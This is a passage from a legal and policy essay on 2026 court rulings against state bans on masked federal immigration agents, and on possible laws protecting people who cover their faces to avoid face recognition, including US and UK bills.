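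Snyder left in force a companion rule requiring plainclothes officers to display their agency and a name or badge number, but the Ninth Circuit blocked that rule too in *United States v. California*. Snyder had considered how much it interfered with federal work. The appeals judges held that the degree of interference didn't matter, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, forbids any direct state regulation of federal operations, even if the state treats its own officers the same way. They relied on a 1920 case in which Maryland had tried to make a federal postal driver get a state driving licence, and they declined to weigh California's public safety concerns. California Courts Newsroom's *California's second ICE mask ban attempt appears dead under new ruling* (2026) reports that the decision seemed to doom a revised mask ban.

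In July, Judge Robert Payne followed the Ninth Circuit and blocked Virginia's law making it a misdemeanour for officers to cover their faces on duty. Virginia argued that masked agents create danger. Payne answered that this concerned "the wisdom of the federal policy", which is for federal authorities to decide (Volokh, *Virginia Law Banning Law Enforcement Officer Masks Blocked as to ICE*, 2026). An appeals court kept the order in place in November. Judge Toby Heytens wrote that states "may not issue orders directly to the federal government", but may forbid their own state and local officers to wear masks (All Virginia News, *Federal appeals court lets Virginia limit local ICE cooperation*, 2026). Judge Robert King dissented, arguing that the order restricts the state's traditional police powers.

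In New York, Judge Mae D'Agostino blocked a similar law in August. She called the state "well-intentioned" and said the issue was "constitutionality—not transparency", according to KSL's *Judge rules New York can't ban federal agents from wearing face coverings*. Gothamist's *Federal judge blocks New York's ban on ICE agents wearing masks* reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania had reached a similar result.

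| State rule | Court and date (2026) | Effect on federal agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, no masks | District court, 9 February | Blocked | The state exempted its own officers |
| California, visible identification | Ninth Circuit, 22 April | Blocked | Direct regulation of federal operations |
| Virginia, no masks and visible identification | District court, 2 July; Fourth Circuit, 23 November | Blocked | Direct regulation |
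| New York, no masks and visible identification | District court, 3 August | Blocked | Direct regulation |

These rulings are all preliminary, and none rests on a right to anonymity. They concern which government may give orders to federal agents. Congress could require every agent to show his face, and the Department of Homeland Security could order it on its own. The agents' victories therefore don't help the marcher, and she can't complain that judges have recognised a right for agents that they deny to her.

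Under this reasoning, Virginia might still be able to charge a masked federal agent with the same felony the marcher risks. Payne distinguished the officers' mask law from rules about conduct that "any ordinary citizen could perform", which a state may sometimes apply to federal employees, and the felony is a rule of that kind. The agent would probably argue that his mask was protective equipment, or that federal law protects him because he wore it as a necessary part of his job. Courts would then have to decide whether the mask was necessary, a question they have avoided so far.

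### Must public power be identifiable?

One judge did reach the merits of masking. On 7 January 2026, agents stopped Anderson Urquilla-Ramos, a 21-year-old from El Salvador, as he drove through West Virginia. The only reason they gave was a plastic cover on his number plate. Masked men then got out of a black Ford Explorer with no number plate and handcuffed him, although he had shown them a driving licence and a work permit.

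In *Urquilla-Ramos v. Trump* (2026), Judge Joseph Goodwin of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia ordered Urquilla-Ramos's release. He held that using masked agents for a civil immigration arrest, with no warrant and no stated reason to hide their identities, was an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment. He reasoned that government force is legitimate only if it comes from "identifiable public officers" who answer to the public and the courts. On safety, he wrote that "a mask does not stop a bullet," according to MetroNews' *ICE officers violate Constitution when making arrests while masked* (2026). He distinguished genuine undercover work from this kind of masking, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Urquilla-Ramos v. Trump*. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the government had not disputed the facts or explained the arrest,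 so a better-defended case might end differently.

Goodwin's principle is sound, and it explains why an officer and a marcher deserve different treatment even when they wear the same scarf for the same reason. A marcher may run if a stranger orders her into a car, but she commits an offence if she resists a lawful arrest, so she needs to know whether the person holding her is an officer. Afterwards she needs to know whom to complain about. The New York City Bar Association's *On the Continued Use of Masks by Law Enforcement* objects to masks partly because they make it harder for people to get redress when officers violate their rights. A marcher has no comparable power over the people around her, and nobody needs her name to challenge an arrest or a use of force.

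The principle doesn't quite prove that officers must show their faces. A large badge number would let a court trace an officer without letting a website find out where he lives, and California's identification rule accepted a number in place of a name. But if his face is bare, a bystander with a photograph and a face recognition search engine can find his name, and he has as much reason to fear that as the marcher does. The case for a visible number is therefore much stronger than the case for a bare face, although a number is easy to miss in a struggle and a witness may remember a face. A fair rule might let officers cover their faces where there is a specific threat, if the number stays legible and somebody independent can match it to a name.

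ICE does not currently let people decline a face scan, but it lets each agent decide whether to show their own face.

The same principle limits when protesters can claim a right to hide. Masked people who surround a passer-by or block the door of a synagogue are exercising power over somebody, and their victims need to know who they are. An immigration agent who goes to a march on his day off has no more power than the other marchers, and should be as free as they are to cover his face.

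## How could AI rules protect people who hide?

Few AI rules deal with people who try to avoid recognition, and the clearest one works against them. From December 2027, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including most face recognition for crowds, to guard where appropriate against "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make software err. A company that sells face recognition cameras to police will therefore have a legal reason to make them work on protesters who wear face paint to avoid being identified.

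Legislators could adopt six rules to protect people who hide. All six could be ordinary statutes or codes, which a later parliament could repeal, so none would give people a protected right to hide. Some would give them more freedom to hide, and others would give them a limited claim not to be recognised.

The rules would also affect people with other reasons to hide. One is a man who has stolen from several shops and is on a watchlist. Another is a woman who has moved to a new town to escape a violent ex-partner. The ex-partner regularly uploads old photographs of her to a public face search site such as PimEyes, hoping to find a recent picture that shows where she lives.

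### Mask laws and police stops

A mask law could include this exception: "It is a defence that the person covered her face to avoid automated identification, or to avoid exposure online, unless she did so to commit an offence or escape arrest." The marcher in Virginia could then use her honest explanation of her scarf as a defence, rather than incriminating herself by giving it.

A vandal could give the same explanation, and an officer in the street couldn't tell the difference. England's defence for people carrying flares is a reasonable compromise, since it requires some evidence of the excuse. The harm would fall mostly on victims of masked offenders, since some offenders would escape. A general ban would also have little effect, because most people who mask to hide their identity could claim the exception. A legislature that accepts the exception might do better to replace the ban with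 a narrow offence like New York's.

No jurisdiction seems to have such an exception. Berlin's assembly law comes close, and the House of Lords rejected a broader defence in March. British Transport Police, which polices the railways, accepts part of the idea. Under its *LFR Legal Mandate* (2026), people may normally keep their faces covered as they pass the cameras, and commanders would not use the power to order masks off "solely" to help live face recognition. A commander who also had another reason might still use it. The document dates from February, before the new English offence took effect.

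Another rule would forbid officers to stop or search people mainly because they avoided a camera or covered their faces in front of one. Essex and Sussex police already give their officers similar instructions, but a force can change its own procedures. Parliament could put the rule in the statutory code on stop and search, which already forbids officers to treat a person's race or previous convictions as grounds for suspicion unless they have a suspect's description to match. Police would lose few good leads, because avoiding a camera is weak evidence of guilt.

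Officers could get round this rule by giving another reason for the stop, so it would work only if they kept records. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, asked the city's mayor whether people could get a record after a live recognition stop. The mayor replied that police don't have to make one when they stop and speak to someone. Garbett counts 925 people in 2025 whom the Metropolitan Police stopped after a scan without taking further action, compared with 1,130 arrests.

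### Cameras that people can avoid

The law could allow live face recognition only where people who see the notice can reach their destination by another reasonable route. The marcher would then have a claim not to be recognised, but only if she noticed the sign and took the detour.

Garbett has seen London police put cameras outside shopping centres, markets and railway stations, where people are already within range by the time they see the sign. A rule that lets people avoid the cameras would be hardest to apply at stations. British Transport Police choose stations partly because wanted people pass through them, and a small station may have only one entrance. Police would have to leave a gate unscanned or stay away, and wanted people who read the sign would use the unscanned gate.

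That is the main drawback, but the rule would also burden people who avoid the cameras. A detour is harder for a wheelchair user, and somebody who lives beside a permanent camera would have to take one every day. A police force might also describe a half-mile walk as reasonable, so the rule should set a maximum distance. Sussex's procedure already requires sites that people can avoid, but no statute seems to. The rule would not limit retrospective searches.

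### People who make and study the tools

Most people can't design an adversarial pattern themselves, so their freedom to wear one depends on others being free to publish it. A law could protect anyone who makes, publishes or tests a means of preventing recognition, unless they intend to help with a particular crime.

The closest existing protection is a 2022 US Justice Department policy that tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law. It is a poor fit for people who hide, because it mainly protects those who look for flaws to get them fixed, and an artist who publishes a face pattern to defeat recognition wants the flaw to remain. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

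The rule should exclude impersonation. Smart's list of evasion tools includes spectacle frames that Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed in 2016. One pair made a recognition system identify a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich. Someone could use frames like these to unlock another person's account or make police suspect an innocent person. A pattern that only prevents a match doesn't create those risks.

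Operators would have to update their software more often, but they would also learn from what others published, as the researchers who defeated Fawkes did. Buyers need protection from sellers' exaggerations, so the rule should leave consumer law unchanged.

### Another way to prove who you are

In China, measures that took effect in June 2025 bar organisations from making face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. Organisations must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses a face scan. A gym in Shanghai, for example, could let those members in with a card.

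These rules give much less protection from the state. Organisations may install face recognition in public places where public security requires it, if they put up prominent signs. The measures also encourage companies to verify identity through national databases, which reduces the number of companies that store faces but involves the government in more identity checks.

In Europe, the duty to offer an alternative comes from data protection law. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, an organisation relying on consent must offer an alternative without extra cost or restrictions, because consent isn't free if people have no other choice. In February 2024 Britain's data regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 employees to record their working hours. Serco had not offered them an alternative, such as a card or fob.

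American travellers can decline a face scan at airport checkpoints and show their identity documents to an officer instead, but this option depends on the policy of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. In 2023 an agent wrongly told Senator Jeff Merkley that declining would cause significant delays, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*. An operator can undermine any alternative to a scan by making it slow or letting people believe it is slow.

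The TSA opposed an amendment that would have written its own opt-out policy into law, according to *TSA fought proposal to require facial recognition opt-outs at airports*, a news report republished by Senator Jeff Merkley's office. Merkley and senators from both parties then introduced the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025*. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, it would make a document check without biometrics the default and require a passenger's express consent before each scan. Members of trusted traveller schemes would only be able to opt out. The ACLU (2025) supported the bill mainly because it would stop later administrations from dropping the current safeguards.

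Airlines lobbied against the bill, claiming that it would slow travel and reduce security, according to HSToday's *Airline Industry Lobbies Against Bill That Would Restrict TSA Use*. The bill would put some of the burden on airlines, but the TSA would also need more staff and passengers would wait in longer queues. It did not get out of committee in the summer of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed*. LegiScan's *US SB1691* (2025) still lists it as pending in committee.

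Requiring a non-biometric alternative lets people refuse a face scan, but it doesn't make them anonymous, because a traveller who uses the alternative still shows a document with her name on it. The requirement also works only where people want to prove who they are. A shop that scans customers for known thieves can't offer an alternative, because thieves wouldn't choose to identify themselves, so requiring one would amount to a ban on watchlists.

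### Software that identifies people despite a covering

If software can identify the marcher with her scarf on, an exception in the mask law does little to protect her. A further rule could forbid anyone to use software to identify a person who has covered her face, to generate an image of the hidden part, or to track her by her walk, voice, clothes or belongings. It could let police do these things, with independent approval, when looking for a suspect in a listed serious crime. The rule would give the marcher a claim not to be recognised that would still protect her as the software improved.

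No government seems to have adopted a limit specifically for covered faces, but some proposals reach beyond the face. The *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in the US Senate in February 2026, covers recognition by voice, gait or any other "immutable characteristic ascertained from a distance". A yellow coat isn't immutable, so officers could still follow the marcher by hers. In Britain, the Home Office asked the public whether its new law should apply to tools that identify clothes, bags and vehicles. The law reform group JUSTICE (2026) wants the law to cover any policing tool that identifies, matches, monitors or profiles people. That is better than listing body parts, because police could not avoid the law by switching to a new technique.

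A thief could abuse such a rule by putting on a surgical mask so that a shop's software had to ignore him. Legislators could prevent this by limiting the rule to streets and public assemblies and letting shops ask customers to uncover their faces. The rule would still harm some victims. For example, a woman whose phone was snatched by a masked man might learn that police could have traced him by his jacket, but weren't allowed to because the theft wasn't serious enough to be on the list of exempt crimes.

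### How the rules work for three people

| Rule | What it secures | The marcher | The shoplifter | The woman in hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in mask laws | Freedom to hide | Can keep her scarf on | Can mask in the street, but a shop can turn him away | Can cover her face outdoors, which does nothing about old pictures |
| Avoiding a camera is not suspicion | Freedom to hide | Can turn away without being stopped for it | The same, unless an officer recognises him | The same |
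| Avoidable cameras | Claim not to be recognised, if she takes the detour | Can reach the march unscanned | Can avoid police cameras, but not the shop's | Little help |
| Protection for toolmakers | Freedom to hide | Better patterns | Better patterns | Better cloaks for new pictures |
| Non-biometric alternative | Claim not to be scanned in an identity check | No help at a march | No help | Fewer databases hold her face |
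| Limits on identifying covered people | Claim not to be recognised | Her scarf keeps working | No help, if shops are exempt | Helps only with pictures in which her face is covered |

These rules protect the woman least, although she has the best reason to hide. Her former partner isn't a police officer, and he doesn't need a camera because he already has her photographs. She needs the law to regulate the search site, for example by requiring it to let people search only for their own faces, after a live check that the face is theirs. PimEyes presents itself as a way for people to find their own pictures online, but anyone can upload a photograph of somebody else. She can ask such a site to leave her out of its results, but she has to find each site and send it her picture.

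Police cameras may help a woman who is hiding from a former partner. British Transport Police put people on watchlists if they are under a stalking or domestic abuse protection order and their presence at the station could show that they had broken a condition. If her former partner is under such an order, a camera at her station could identify him. But a camera could also find her if he has reported her missing, so officers would need to ask her what she wants before telling anyone that she is safe.

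The drawback of these rules is that two of them would help the shoplifter avoid police cameras. His case is typical, since Garbett reports that the Metropolitan Police use live recognition mostly to make arrests for theft, not violence. But a shop's watchlist may include people whom no court has convicted, and the shoplifter can't avoid a camera at a shop's only door. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, argues that police and private companies should follow consistent standards when they use live recognition in public spaces. Consistent standards would help people whom a shop has listed by mistake more than any right to wear a mask would.

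### Where the British plans stand

On 4 November 2026, the British government announced its plans for a statute. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police use of face recognition must be "intelligence led and proportionate", and allowed only when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area. A new watchdog will oversee police use and could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. Ministers also promise a statutory code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses, including shops.

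The condition about wanted people is weak, because wanted people could be present in almost any busy part of a large city. If the final wording is no stricter, police will be about as free to choose sites as they already are under the Metropolitan Police's policy.

The consultation paper proposed a law covering only law enforcement. The government now intends it to cover other public bodies as well, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), but has not yet published the text. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, which rules would go in the statute and which in the code, and who would enforce the rules on businesses.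 He expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not introduced by mid-November. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including live facial recognition, according to its *New inquiry* (2026).

The November announcement doesn't mention covering one's face or avoiding cameras. The Home Office's consultation came slightly closer, because its factors for judging an intrusion on privacy included whether police acquire biometric data "voluntarily or involuntarily". By that standard, a camera that people can easily avoid intrudes less than one at a station's only entrance, so the factor could support a rule on where police place cameras. The promised police code would be a good place for that rule and for the rule that avoiding a camera isn't suspicious. The consultation also suggested that police might be justified in using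 recognition before a protest, if this helped keep the event safe for most people there.

### Bills in the United States

American bills mostly try to stop agencies from running the software. Markey's bill would forbid immigration officers to acquire or use biometric surveillance systems within the country. They would have 30 days to delete what they had already collected, the government could not use new scans as evidence, and people could sue. The ban would also cover information from systems run by others, so immigration officers could not rely on another agency's search the way New York police did in the Columbia case.

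In September 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal and four colleagues reintroduced a wider bill to stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance (IANS, 2026, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*). Agencies could use such systems only if Congress explicitly authorised them (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Neither bill would affect shops or face search sites.

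License plate readers have critics in both parties. Smalley (2026) describes two bills in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*. One, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would add safeguards. The other, from Bernie Sanders and others, is broader and would bar federal agencies from using plate readers and cut federal funding for states that deploy them. These bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

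Markey's bill contains nothing on masks or evasion. If it passed, an immigration officer could not lawfully scan the marcher in Richmond, but Virginia could still prosecute her for wearing the scarf.

### Rules for hiding, or a ban?

The best argument for banning recognition in public is that a ban protects people who can't hide or don't know that they need to. It also puts the burden on the operator instead of the people being watched. Smart points out that a ban would make evasion tools unnecessary. EFF, the American digital rights group, argues that face recognition is so dangerous that governments should not use it at all, and cites a newspaper report that immigration agents had scanned faces 100,000 times.

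Supporters of a complete ban can also point to problems with partial bans. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the civil liberties group Statewatch warns Britain against copying the EU's AI Act because it considers the Act's safeguards vague and easy to get round.

The best argument for protecting people who hide is that a scarf can still work when the operator of a machine perception system breaks the law. Rules that protect hiding also let police keep using these systems to search for a missing child or a stalker who has broken a court order, which a complete ban on the systems would prevent.

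A complete ban would also be hard to pass in Britain. In the Home Office's survey of 3,920 adults, only 8% said that using live recognition to fight crime was never acceptable. Support ranged from 89% for murder to 56% for antisocial behaviour. These results fit a narrower law better than a ban or the present freedom to use it. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends a statute with general rules and safeguards, and secondary legislation with detailed rules for particular uses. Garbett wants a statute that limits live recognition to the most serious and urgent crimes and bans other uses, including by businesses.

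A limit like Garbett's would protect the marcher from most scans without any effort from her, so it would help her more than a rule about where cameras can be placed. The woman in hiding would gain most from a ban on searching for strangers' faces online. A legislature that adopted both should still allow the scarf, because San Francisco's police found ways to get searches done after the city banned them.
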